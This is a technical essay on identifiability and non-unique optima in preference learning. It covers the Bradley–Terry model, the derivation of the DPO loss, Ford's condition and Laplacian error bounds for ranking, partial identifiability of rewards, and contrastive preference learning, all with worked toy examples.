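# Identifiability and non-unique optima in preference learning

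## Background: preference data, scores and policies

Preference learning trains a model on comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two candidate outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model being trained to fit many such choices. Developers of large language models use it late in training to turn a system that continues text into one that answers questions well. One popular algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in the paper *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

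DPO and similar methods minimise a loss, which measures how badly the model fits the recorded preferences. This loss depends only on differences between responses, and the data cover a tiny share of the responses a language model could give. Many models can therefore reach the same lowest loss yet behave differently. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited observations of a given kind would determine its value.

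### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses to it, and a label for which response won. It is usually written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $w$ stands for the winner and $l$ for the loser. For example, take the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and suppose only three responses exist. Response A wrongly attributes the color to reflections from the sea. Response B says only "scattering". Response C explains the scattering properly. A rater who picks C over A produces the pair $(x, C, A)$.

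Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the standard reason for asking raters to compare two responses instead of scoring each one: a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still know which of two is more accurate. These comparisons are still judgements, however. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. A model of the data therefore has to allow for chance in the labels.

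The Bradley–Terry model does this by giving each response a score $r(x,y)$, also called its reward, and assuming that

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Let A, B and C have scores 0, 1 and 2. Then C beats B about 73% of the time, since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.731$, and C beats A about 88% of the time. If two scores were equal, each option would win half the time. To estimate scores from data, one minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded pairs, which is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. Zhao treats the model as a local approximation to a messier process, which seems right, so one can use it without believing that human values are one number passed through a logistic curve. However, results about what the data determine hold only to the extent that the approximation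 is accurate.

### Policies and KL divergence

A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to each prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, which developers have typically already fine-tuned on example answers. In the toy case, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the wrong answer, A, is the most likely. In a tabular policy, these three probabilities can take any values that sum to one, whereas a real language model computes them from parameters that all its responses share.

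Training should move the policy towards C without wrecking whatever else the reference policy does well. The usual measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over responses drawn from $\pi$. The divergence equals zero when the two policies agree and is positive otherwise. A policy that always answers C sits at a divergence of $\log(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$ from the reference. If a policy gives positive probability to a response that the reference policy rules out entirely, the divergence is infinite.

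### Reward first, policy second

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its classical form, has two stages. The first fits a reward $r$ to the preference pairs, as above. The second looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts, where the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. With $\beta = 1$, the toy example comes out like this:

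| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |
| Optimal | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |

Always giving the best answer does worse than not training at all, because the KL penalty eats the gain. The last row comes from a closed-form solution:

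$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then divides each product by their sum, $Z(x)$, so that the results sum to one. In the example, the products are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, and $Z = 2.793$.

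Zhao proves the formula with a Lagrange multiplier. There is a shorter route. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Substituting this expression into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi_r$. The optimal policy is therefore unique given a reward for every response and a reference policy. Any ambiguity must arise earlier, from the data not fully determining the reward.

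As the penalty weight $\beta$ grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy can produce. Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible for a real language model because it is a sum over every possible response. Practical RLHF therefore approximates the optimum by sampling responses from the policy, scoring them and updating the policy.

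### The DPO loss

DPO removes both the separate reward model and the sampling. Its derivation starts from the expression for $r(x,y)$ above, which shows that an optimal policy determines the reward it optimizes, up to the term $\beta \log Z(x)$. Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt cancels this term, because it depends only on $x$.

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

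The normalising constant has gone. It depends on the prompt and on nothing else, so both responses carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ and the subtraction removes it. The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. DPO replaces $\pi_r$ by a policy $\pi_\theta$ with trainable parameters $\theta$. The quantity $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is then the implicit reward of a response, and the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's is the margin $m$. The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded labels, averaged over the preference pairs:

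$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l).$$ For the optimal policy in the table, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are $-1.03$, $-0.03$ and $0.97$. These are the original scores 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by $\log Z \approx 1.03$.

The margin measures movement relative to the reference policy, so it can be positive even when the policy does not favour the winner. For example, the reference policy prefers A to C by five to two, so a policy that gives them even odds has a margin of $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$ for C over A.

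The derivation also changes where the KL penalty applies. In RLHF, the penalty is a separate term that applies to any response the policy might produce. The DPO loss has no such term. The penalty enters only through the form of the implicit reward, and the loss uses only the responses in the recorded pairs. According to *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), this is why a policy trained with DPO may generate responses outside the reference policy's range, while the penalty in RLHF prevents this because it applies to fresh samples.

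### What "identifiable" means

Suppose each value of a model's unknown quantity $\theta$ implies a distribution of data $P_\theta$. Then $\theta$ is identifiable if $P_\theta = P_{\theta'}$ only when $\theta = \theta'$. Often $\theta$ is identifiable only up to some equivalence, such as adding a constant. Here $P_\theta$ includes the rule for choosing which responses to compare, and knowing it exactly amounts to having infinitely many labels from the same source.

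A quantity is not identifiable if it can change without changing any probability in the data. Whether comparisons identify a reward depends on the model. Under Bradley–Terry, the amount of noise in a comparison is fixed in advance, and the reward is identifiable up to an additive constant. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a more flexible model, in which each response has a Gaussian reward with its own mean and standard deviation. Pairwise labels cannot determine both, because doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every preference probability unchanged. The paper addresses this with extra information about individual responses, which it calls anchors.

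Identifiability is easy to confuse with the existence of a minimum. Let the true scores of B and C differ by 1, and collect five labels between them. The difference is identifiable, since C's long-run win rate of 73% corresponds to a difference of 1 and to no other. But with probability $0.731^5$, about 21%, C wins all five times. The loss on those five labels then keeps falling as the fitted difference grows, and no finite difference minimises it. (DPO has its own version: under the assumptions of *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), every global minimiser has infinite margins.)

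Scores can be identifiable even when the loss on a particular dataset has many minima, and they can be unidentifiable even when the minimum is unique. Suppose raters compare random pairs from A, B and C, and the first four labels all concern B and C, with two wins each. The loss on these labels doesn't depend on A's score, so it has many minima, but the scores are identifiable from the full procedure because later labels will include A. Now suppose the raters never compare A with anything. Adding a small penalty on the squared size of the scores makes the minimum unique and sets A's score to exactly zero, but that value comes entirely from the penalty because no label involves A.

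Estimates can also be inaccurate because there are too few labels. If the scores of B and C differ by 1, ten labels comparing them estimate that difference with a standard error of roughly 0.7, which makes the estimate nearly useless. A thousand labels reduce the error to about 0.07. More labels of the same kind reduce inaccuracy, but even a billion labels comparing B and C would not help determine the score of A if A is never compared with anything.

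The literature does conflate identifiability with the existence of finite estimates. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on reward modelling, reports the classical result that Bradley–Terry estimates are identifiable up to a constant when the comparison graph is strongly connected. In this graph, the nodes are responses and an edge joins any two that someone compared. The graph is strongly connected if one can get from any response to any other by following recorded wins. Identifiability requires only that the graph be connected, while the direction of the wins affects whether finite estimates exist.

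### A harmless constant

Adding 10 to the rewards of A, B and C leaves every difference between them unchanged, so the preference probabilities stay the same. The optimal policy also stays the same, because each exponential in the closed-form solution and $Z(x)$ gain the same factor $e^{10/\beta}$, which cancels. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because each preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* calls two rewards equivalent when they differ only by a function $c(x)$ of the prompt.

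Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts, so a reward of 3 on one prompt and 5 on another cannot be compared as levels of quality. The constant does not affect which policy is best, as long as it is the same for all responses to the prompt. If the responses fall into groups that no comparison connects, each group has its own constant, and changing only one of these constants changes the policy.

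### The uniqueness claim and what it assumes

*Direct Preference Optimization* addresses the per-prompt constant with a theorem that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives this reward. If two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ had implicit rewards in the same class, those rewards would differ by a constant for each prompt, so $\pi'$ would equal $\pi$ times a factor that depends only on the prompt. Both policies' probabilities sum to one for each prompt, so the factor is one and the policies are the same. The theorem assumes that the reference policy gives every response positive probability.

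This result is correct, but it only matches reward classes with policies one to one. It does not establish that a set of preference pairs picks out a single reward class. For that, the data must fix the reward difference between any two responses to a prompt. The last step of the proof uses the fact that probabilities sum to one over all responses, so the factor must be common to all of them. If the data fix ratios only among the compared responses, the probabilities of those responses can shrink together while the uncompared responses gain the remainder. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *C-3DPO* that with a single pair, the loss supplies one constraint for two probabilities.

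Some papers state the missing assumption explicitly. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) assume that every response has a positive chance of entering a comparison, "to avoid degenerate identifiability issues". Under this assumption, they prove that DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related method that fits the margin to a finite target, each have a unique optimum. Without it, a policy can be optimal for the DPO loss as long as it agrees with the ideal policy on the responses in the data, as described in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

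Coverage is the extent to which the compared responses include those that the reference, trained or ideal policy would produce. Gaps in coverage are most harmful among high-reward responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that when these responses are missing from the pairs, the data alone may not identify their reward, and the loss contains no direct signal to raise their probability.

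### How much a dataset leaves out

Full coverage is a long way from anything practical. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments from which a language model builds text; the figure is an assumption, of a realistic size). The number of possible responses exactly 100 tokens long is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}.$$

A typical preference dataset compares two responses per prompt. One of the datasets in *Direct Preference Optimization* has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in one compared pair. Other datasets have slightly more responses per prompt. In HelpSteer, a collection of rated responses that Chen and colleagues use, most prompts have at most four. A tabular policy on one prompt with $N$ possible responses has $N-1$ free parameters, and one pair can fix one of them.

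Most of those $10^{470}$ strings are gibberish, and a decent reference policy gives them almost no probability. But even if only two tokens were plausible at each of the 100 positions, there would still be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, plausible responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) call the part of the space covered by comparisons "minuscule" and say that full coverage is impossible in practice.

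A better objection is that real models are not tabular. *ResponseRank* notes that in RLHF each item is typically a unique prompt–response pair, and that developers fit a function of the response's features instead of giving each item a separate score, as the classical theory does. A label on one explanation of why the sky is blue therefore also changes the scores of similar explanations that nobody compared. This is surely why preference training works. But how far the change spreads, and in which direction, depends on the network and how it represents text. *ResponseRank* interprets the classical results to mean that meaningful comparisons extend only to items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

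## Ranking from paired comparisons: when the data fix the scores

The classical theory of connected comparisons began with chess. In the 1920s, tournament players usually met each opponent twice, and organisers ranked them by games won, according to *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), an English translation of a paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Counting wins is fair only when everyone faces the same opponents, because six wins over beginners show less skill than six wins over masters.

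In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, Zermelo (1929) gave each player $i$ a positive strength $\alpha_i$ and assumed that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $\alpha_i/(\alpha_i+\alpha_j)$. If $s_i = \log \alpha_i$, this probability equals $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$, which is now called the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo estimated the strengths by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the recorded results most probable. The same strengths minimise the logistic loss on those results.

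Such an estimate doesn't always exist. Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)* (2013) that Zermelo used the first half of his own paper to establish when the likelihood has a maximum, by dividing tournaments into disjoint groups of players. The field was then mostly dormant for about 25 years, in Glickman's account, until publications such as Bradley and Terry's in 1952 revived it.

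### Ford's condition

Lester Ford stated the condition in 1957 in the form that statisticians still use. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes the two failures it excludes. First, the items may fall into two groups that are never compared with each other, so there is no basis for rating one group against the other. Second, the groups may be compared, but one may win every time. Doubling the strength of every item in the winning group then always makes the results more probable, so no finite strengths maximize that probability.

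Ford's condition is that for every split of the items into two nonempty groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. This is equivalent to strong connectivity, which means that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other.

To see why the condition is enough, choose any direction in which to move the scores, other than shifting them all equally, and let $T$ be the group of items whose scores rise fastest. Under the condition, some item outside $T$ has beaten an item in $T$. As the scores move further in the chosen direction, the probability of that result approaches zero, so its loss grows without limit, while the loss on every other label stays above zero. The total loss therefore goes to infinity in every such direction, so it must have a minimum.

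If the comparison graph is connected, the scores that minimize the loss are unique up to a constant added to every score, because the loss is strictly convex apart from that constant. This holds whoever won the comparisons. A convention such as making the scores sum to zero removes the constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that Ford's condition remains necessary and sufficient under any linear convention that removes the constant.

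### Four items

Suppose A beats B in three of four comparisons and C beats D in three of four, and nobody compares A or B with C or D. The loss on the A–B comparisons is smallest when the model's probability that A beats B is $\sigma(s_A - s_B) = 3/4$, which makes the gap $s_A - s_B = \log 3 \approx 1.10$. The gap between C and D is also $\log 3$. The loss does not depend on the offset between the pairs, $t = s_B - s_C$, so $t$ can take any value.

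The comparison graph has two connected components, so the scores have two free constants, one for each component. Adding the same amount to both constants doesn't change any difference between scores, so only the offset between the components could matter.

No amount of data can rank items across such a divide, as Bong and Rinaldo (2021) write in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*. They conclude from this that the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist, but it would be more exact to say that there are infinitely many estimates, since every value of $t$ gives the same lowest loss.

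Which one a program returns can depend on where it starts. Zermelo's own algorithm, in Hunter's presentation, repeatedly replaces each strength by

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow W_i \Big/ \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{m_{ij}}{\alpha_i + \alpha_j},$$

where $W_i$ is the number of wins for $i$ and $m_{ij}$ the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. On these eight labels, the update gives A three quarters of the combined strength of A and B and gives B one quarter, so their total never changes. If all four strengths start at 1, A and C both end at 1.5. If A and B start at 10 instead, A ends up ten times as strong as C. Both answers minimise the loss.

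If B now beats C once, the loss gains a term $\log(1+e^{-t})$, which shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows but never reaches it. The graph is connected, so $t$ is identifiable, but its estimate diverges to infinity. The gaps inside the two pairs stay at $\log 3$, because no label's loss term depends on both $t$ and one of those gaps.

Finally, suppose C beats B once. The two new labels together contribute $\log(1+e^{-t}) + \log(1+e^{t})$, which is smallest at $t = 0$. Shifted to sum to zero, the scores of A, B, C and D are $\log 3$, 0, 0 and $-\log 3$. Under the model, A now has a 90% chance of beating D, although nobody has compared them.

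| Labels | Best offset $t$ | Lowest total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Four on A and B, four on C and D | Any value | 4.50, reached for every $t$ |
| The same, plus a win of B over C | Infinite | 4.50, approached but never reached |
| The same, plus a win of C over B | 0 | 5.88, reached only at $t = 0$ |

Data that fail Ford's condition can still yield useful estimates, such as the gap between A and B in the first two rows. Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* analyses such data with a procedure from graph theory. According to Whelan's summary, the procedure finds the pairs whose strength ratio is zero, infinite or unconstrained, and calculates the remaining ratios.

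Enough repeated labels on the same pairs will eventually make infinite estimates finite, provided the graph is connected. Ford's condition then holds once every compared pair has at least one win each way. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) shows that, with $n$ items, at least $k$ labels on each compared pair and a ratio $\kappa$ between the greatest and least strengths, the chance that some pair lacks a win one way is at most $n(n-1)\big(\kappa/(1+\kappa)\big)^k$. For four items and $\kappa = 9$, this bound is about 6% at 50 labels per pair and 0.03% at 100. With one label per pair the bound is useless, and strong connection has to come from cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so two items with a single label between them can never satisfy the condition.

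### The graph Laplacian and its second eigenvalue

One can check four items by eye. For thousands, the standard tool is the graph Laplacian, a matrix $L$ with a row and a column for each item. Its diagonal entry $L_{ii}$ is the number of comparisons that involve item $i$, and its off-diagonal entry $L_{ij}$ is $-m_{ij}$. For any list $v$ of changes to the scores,

$$v^\top L v = \sum_{i<j} m_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2.$$

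This sum is zero exactly when $v$ changes both members of every compared pair by the same amount. The null space of $L$ therefore consists of the changes that leave every compared difference, and so the loss, unchanged. It has one dimension per connected component.

The smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is always zero, because adding the same constant to every score leaves their differences unchanged. The second-smallest, $\lambda_2$, is positive exactly when the graph is connected. It is called the Fiedler value or algebraic connectivity, and it measures how well connected the graph is. In the four-item example, it starts at 0, rises to 0.88 when B beats C and reaches 1.53 when C beats B. It is already positive at the middle stage, when the estimated offset is infinite, because $L$ depends on which items were compared and not on which item won.

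The eigenvector for 1.53 is roughly $(1, 0.62, -0.62, -1)$. It raises A and B and lowers C and D, so the least constrained direction is approximately the old offset. The loss curves only weakly in this direction. The loss's matrix of second derivatives is a Laplacian in which each comparison has weight $\sigma'(s_i - s_j)$, equal to 1/4 for evenly matched items and less for unevenly matched ones.

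Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, turned this into an error bound. They assume a connected graph and a known limit on the size of the scores, and they search for the estimate within that limit, so it is always finite. In terms of the count matrix $L$, their result is

$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2 \;\le\; \frac{C\,n}{\lambda_2(L)},$$

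where $\hat{s}_i$ is the estimated score and $C$ depends on the noise and on the limit. Halving the Fiedler value doubles the bound.

With $m$ comparisons in total, the diagonal of $L$ sums to $2m$, which forces $\lambda_2 \le 2m/(n-1)$. The bound can therefore be no better than order $n^2/m$, and Shah and colleagues prove that no method beats that order in the worst case. Some ways of choosing the pairs achieve it and others fall well short:

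| Comparison graph | Worst-case total squared error |
|---|---|
| Every pair | $n^2/m$ |
| Star: one item against each of the others | $n^2/m$ |
| Path: each item against the next in line | Between $n^3/m$ and $n^4/m$ |
| Barbell: two complete halves joined by one pair | Between $n^3/m$ and $n^4/m$ |

Although the star and the path both use only $n-1$ distinct pairs, any two items in a star are at most two steps apart, while errors in a path add up along the chain. For 100 items and the same number of comparisons, the Fiedler value of the path is about 2,000 times smaller than that of the complete graph. The barbell has many pairs, but all the information about how its two halves compare comes through a single link. In simulations with several kinds of true scores, Shah and colleagues found the largest errors on the path and the barbell, as the theory predicts.

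Another result in the same paper seems more important for preference learning. The squared error in the score differences between compared items, averaged over the comparisons, is of order $n/m$ on any connected graph. A model can therefore predict new labels on the same kinds of pairs very well even when its score differences between distant parts of the graph are badly wrong. Testing on held-out pairs from the same source would not reveal this error.

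### How few comparisons are enough

Suppose a designer compares each possible pair independently with probability $p$, so that each item is compared with about $np$ others. An item has no comparisons with probability of about $e^{-np}$, so the expected number of such items is about $n e^{-np}$. For 10,000 items and an average of five opponents, that number is 67. It falls to one when $np$ reaches $\log n \approx 9.2$, and to 0.003 at 15 opponents. This is why $\log n$ appears throughout the theory. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) points out that with $p$ below about $\log n / n$, the comparison graph may well be disconnected and a full ranking impossible.

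Uniform consistency means that the largest error over all items tends to zero as $n$ grows. It took two decades to prove that this holds nearly as soon as the graph is connected. According to Fang and colleagues, Simons and Yao proved uniform consistency for complete graphs in 1999, a 2020 result reduced the requirement to about $(\log n)^3$ opponents per item, and work from 2019 and 2022 reduced it to order $\log n$. These results assume that every pair is equally likely to be compared, which is seldom true in practice.

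For uneven designs, Bong and Rinaldo give a condition for a finite estimate based on the Laplacian with weights $\sigma'(s_i - s_j)$, computed at the true scores. If its second eigenvalue is at least $2 \log n$, Ford's condition fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 evenly matched items, every weight is $1/4$, so a Fiedler value of 74 in the unweighted comparison graph keeps this probability to at most 2%. Lopsided pairs count for less because the weaker item may never win, but Bong and Rinaldo do not assume a limit on how lopsided the pairs are.

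Two papers dated 6 October 2026 bound the errors themselves on irregular graphs. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, take any fixed connected graph and show that if $\lambda_2(L)$ is at least a constant times $\kappa^2 \log n$, then with high probability the estimate exists, is unique and satisfies

$$\max_i |\hat{s}_i - s_i| \;\le\; C \kappa\, \frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{\sqrt{\lambda_2(L)}}.$$

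Up to logarithms and $\kappa$, this bound gives every item the accuracy that Shah and colleagues guarantee on average. Adding comparisons never lowers $\lambda_2$, so it never worsens the bound, whereas many earlier guarantees got worse when some items had far more comparisons than others. The bound holds even if an adversary sees the first results before choosing which extra pairs to compare. Its main weakness is the factor $\kappa^2$, which is about 22,000 if the best and worst scores differ by 5.

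Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error for each pair of items separately by analogy to an electrical circuit. Each compared pair acts as a resistor, and more comparisons mean less resistance. The error in $\hat{s}_i - \hat{s}_j$ then depends mainly on the effective resistance between $i$ and $j$, plus a term of order $(\log n)^2/\lambda_2$ for the graph as a whole. In the finished four-item example, the resistances are 4/3 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 4/3 between C and D. They are in series, so they add up to 4.67, and the standard error of the gap between A and D is about $\sqrt{4.67} \approx 2.2$, as large as the estimated gap itself. The estimated 90% chance of A beating D is therefore very uncertain, and the two labels comparing B and C contribute the largest share of that uncertainty.

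The two papers differ in how many comparisons they need. Suppose each pair is compared with its own probability, never below $p$, and the range of true scores stays bounded. Yang and Ma get a unique finite estimate once $np$ is of order $\log n$, but their error bound tends to zero only if $np$ grows faster than $(\log n)^3$. Han and colleagues need $np$ to grow faster than $(\log n)^2$ for vanishing error. At 10,000 items, $\log n$, $(\log n)^3$ and $(\log n)^2$ are about 9, 780 and 85. These are rates with unspecified constants, so they don't give exact requirements, but all three are well below the 9,999 opponents each item would have in a full round robin. Preference datasets for language models fall short of even the lowest. For example, the HH-RLHF dataset, listed by Fang and colleagues, has one comparison per response. Reward models therefore have to rely on a shared scoring function.

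### When an ambiguity matters

The eight labels described earlier leave the offset $t$ free. The value of $t$ doesn't affect the choice between A and B, but it does determine the best of all four items, which is A if $t$ exceeds $-\log 3$ and C if it is lower. The optimal policy also depends on $t$. If the four items are the only responses to a prompt, with equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, this policy gives A and B a combined probability of $3e^t/(3e^t+1)$. This is 13% at $t=-3$, 75% at $t=0$ and 98% at $t=3$.

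*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) puts this in general terms. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward $R$ would generate in unlimited amounts, and let $g(R)$ be whatever one computes from the reward, such as a policy. The data suffice to determine $g(R)$ if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$. Two rewards that fit the data equally well may then differ by any amount without affecting the result.

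They apply this to an agent that moves between states by taking actions. Each transition from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ earns a reward $R(s,a,s')$, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with those $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$ for some discount $\gamma$ below one. Different data leave different changes to the reward undetermined:

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
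|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any trajectory fragments | Changes on impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; changes on unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | All of the previous row, positive rescaling, and possibly more |
| The policy of a demonstrator who errs less when errors cost more | Any potential shaping; moving reward between possible next states without changing its average |
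| A policy that takes every optimal action | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each transition, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Along a whole trajectory these additions cancel, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If $\Phi$ has the same value at every starting state, all returns shift by the same constant and no comparison between them changes. This shift is like the additive constant in the Bradley–Terry model, except that the distribution of reward among individual steps can also change greatly. Comparisons of fragments determine even the constant, because they include comparisons between a single transition and an empty fragment, whose return is zero. Preference pairs for language models include no such comparisons.

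Noisy comparisons determine more than error-free ones, because a judge who never errs reveals only the order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of upsets also reveals the size of the gap between two scores, which is how one loss in four comparisons gave the estimate of $\log 3$. This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues warn that it will not hold for many other kinds of noise. They also assume that every pair of trajectories is compared infinitely often, so any unknown offsets between unconnected groups add to the ambiguities in the table.

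How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the scores are used. Most of the data sources studied are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data. Error-free comparisons are not always enough when outcomes are random, because they give only the order of the returns. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 10, 6 and 0, and an agent must choose between the middle one for certain and an even chance of the other two. The certain option is better because the gamble's expected return is only 5. If the middle return were 4, the gamble would be better, but the comparisons would be the same.

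Moving a reward to a new environment is riskier. Demonstrations don't determine how reward divides between the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can assign any expected value to an action. Noisy comparisons of trajectories avoid this problem, but they give no information about transitions that could not occur in the original environment. If the agent spends its time making such transitions in the new one, its reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

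## Contrastive preference learning: one loss read as regression and as contrast

Preference pairs can also train agents that act over many steps, by comparing two stretches of behaviour instead of two responses. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) does this without first fitting a reward. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) read its loss both as logistic regression and as noise contrastive estimation, which learns a distribution by distinguishing its samples from noise. Each reading has its own theory of what the data determine. DPO is a special case of CPL, so both theories apply to language models.

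### Preferences as regret

Earlier methods assumed that raters compare the total reward in each segment of behaviour. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Two segments that both stop short of the goal have the same total, so this model predicts that raters are equally likely to prefer either one, even if the robot was heading towards the goal in one and away from it in the other.

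CPL assumes instead that raters compare regret, the amount by which each segment falls short of optimal behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value an agent can expect from state $s$ if it always acts optimally, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the value if it first takes action $a$. The difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the advantage of the action. A segment's score is the discounted sum of its advantages, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the scores of two segments, $\tau^+$ and $\tau^-$, into a probability:

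$$P(\tau^+ \text{ beats } \tau^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau^+} \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\tau^-} \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

"Optimal" here has a particular meaning. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent earns a bonus of $-\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ at each step, which rewards it for staying random. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, with $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$ as the normalising constant. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

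$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

In a one-step task with actions A, B and C, rewards 0, 1 and 2, and $\alpha = 1$, the value of the state is $\log(1 + e + e^2) \approx 2.41$, so the advantages are $-2.41$, $-1.41$ and $-0.41$. Their exponentials are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which are the optimal policy's probabilities.

Replacing the advantage by the log-probability of a trainable policy gives the CPL loss:

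$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E} \log \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_{\tau^+} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha \sum_{\tau^-} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big).$$

Contrastive preference learning reduces to DPO when every segment is a single action, both segments start in the same state (the prompt), and a penalty for leaving the reference policy replaces the bonus for randomness. The advantage of a single action is $r(x,y) - V^*(x)$, and $V^*(x)$ cancels because both segments share the prompt. The penalty turns $\log \pi_\theta$ into $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

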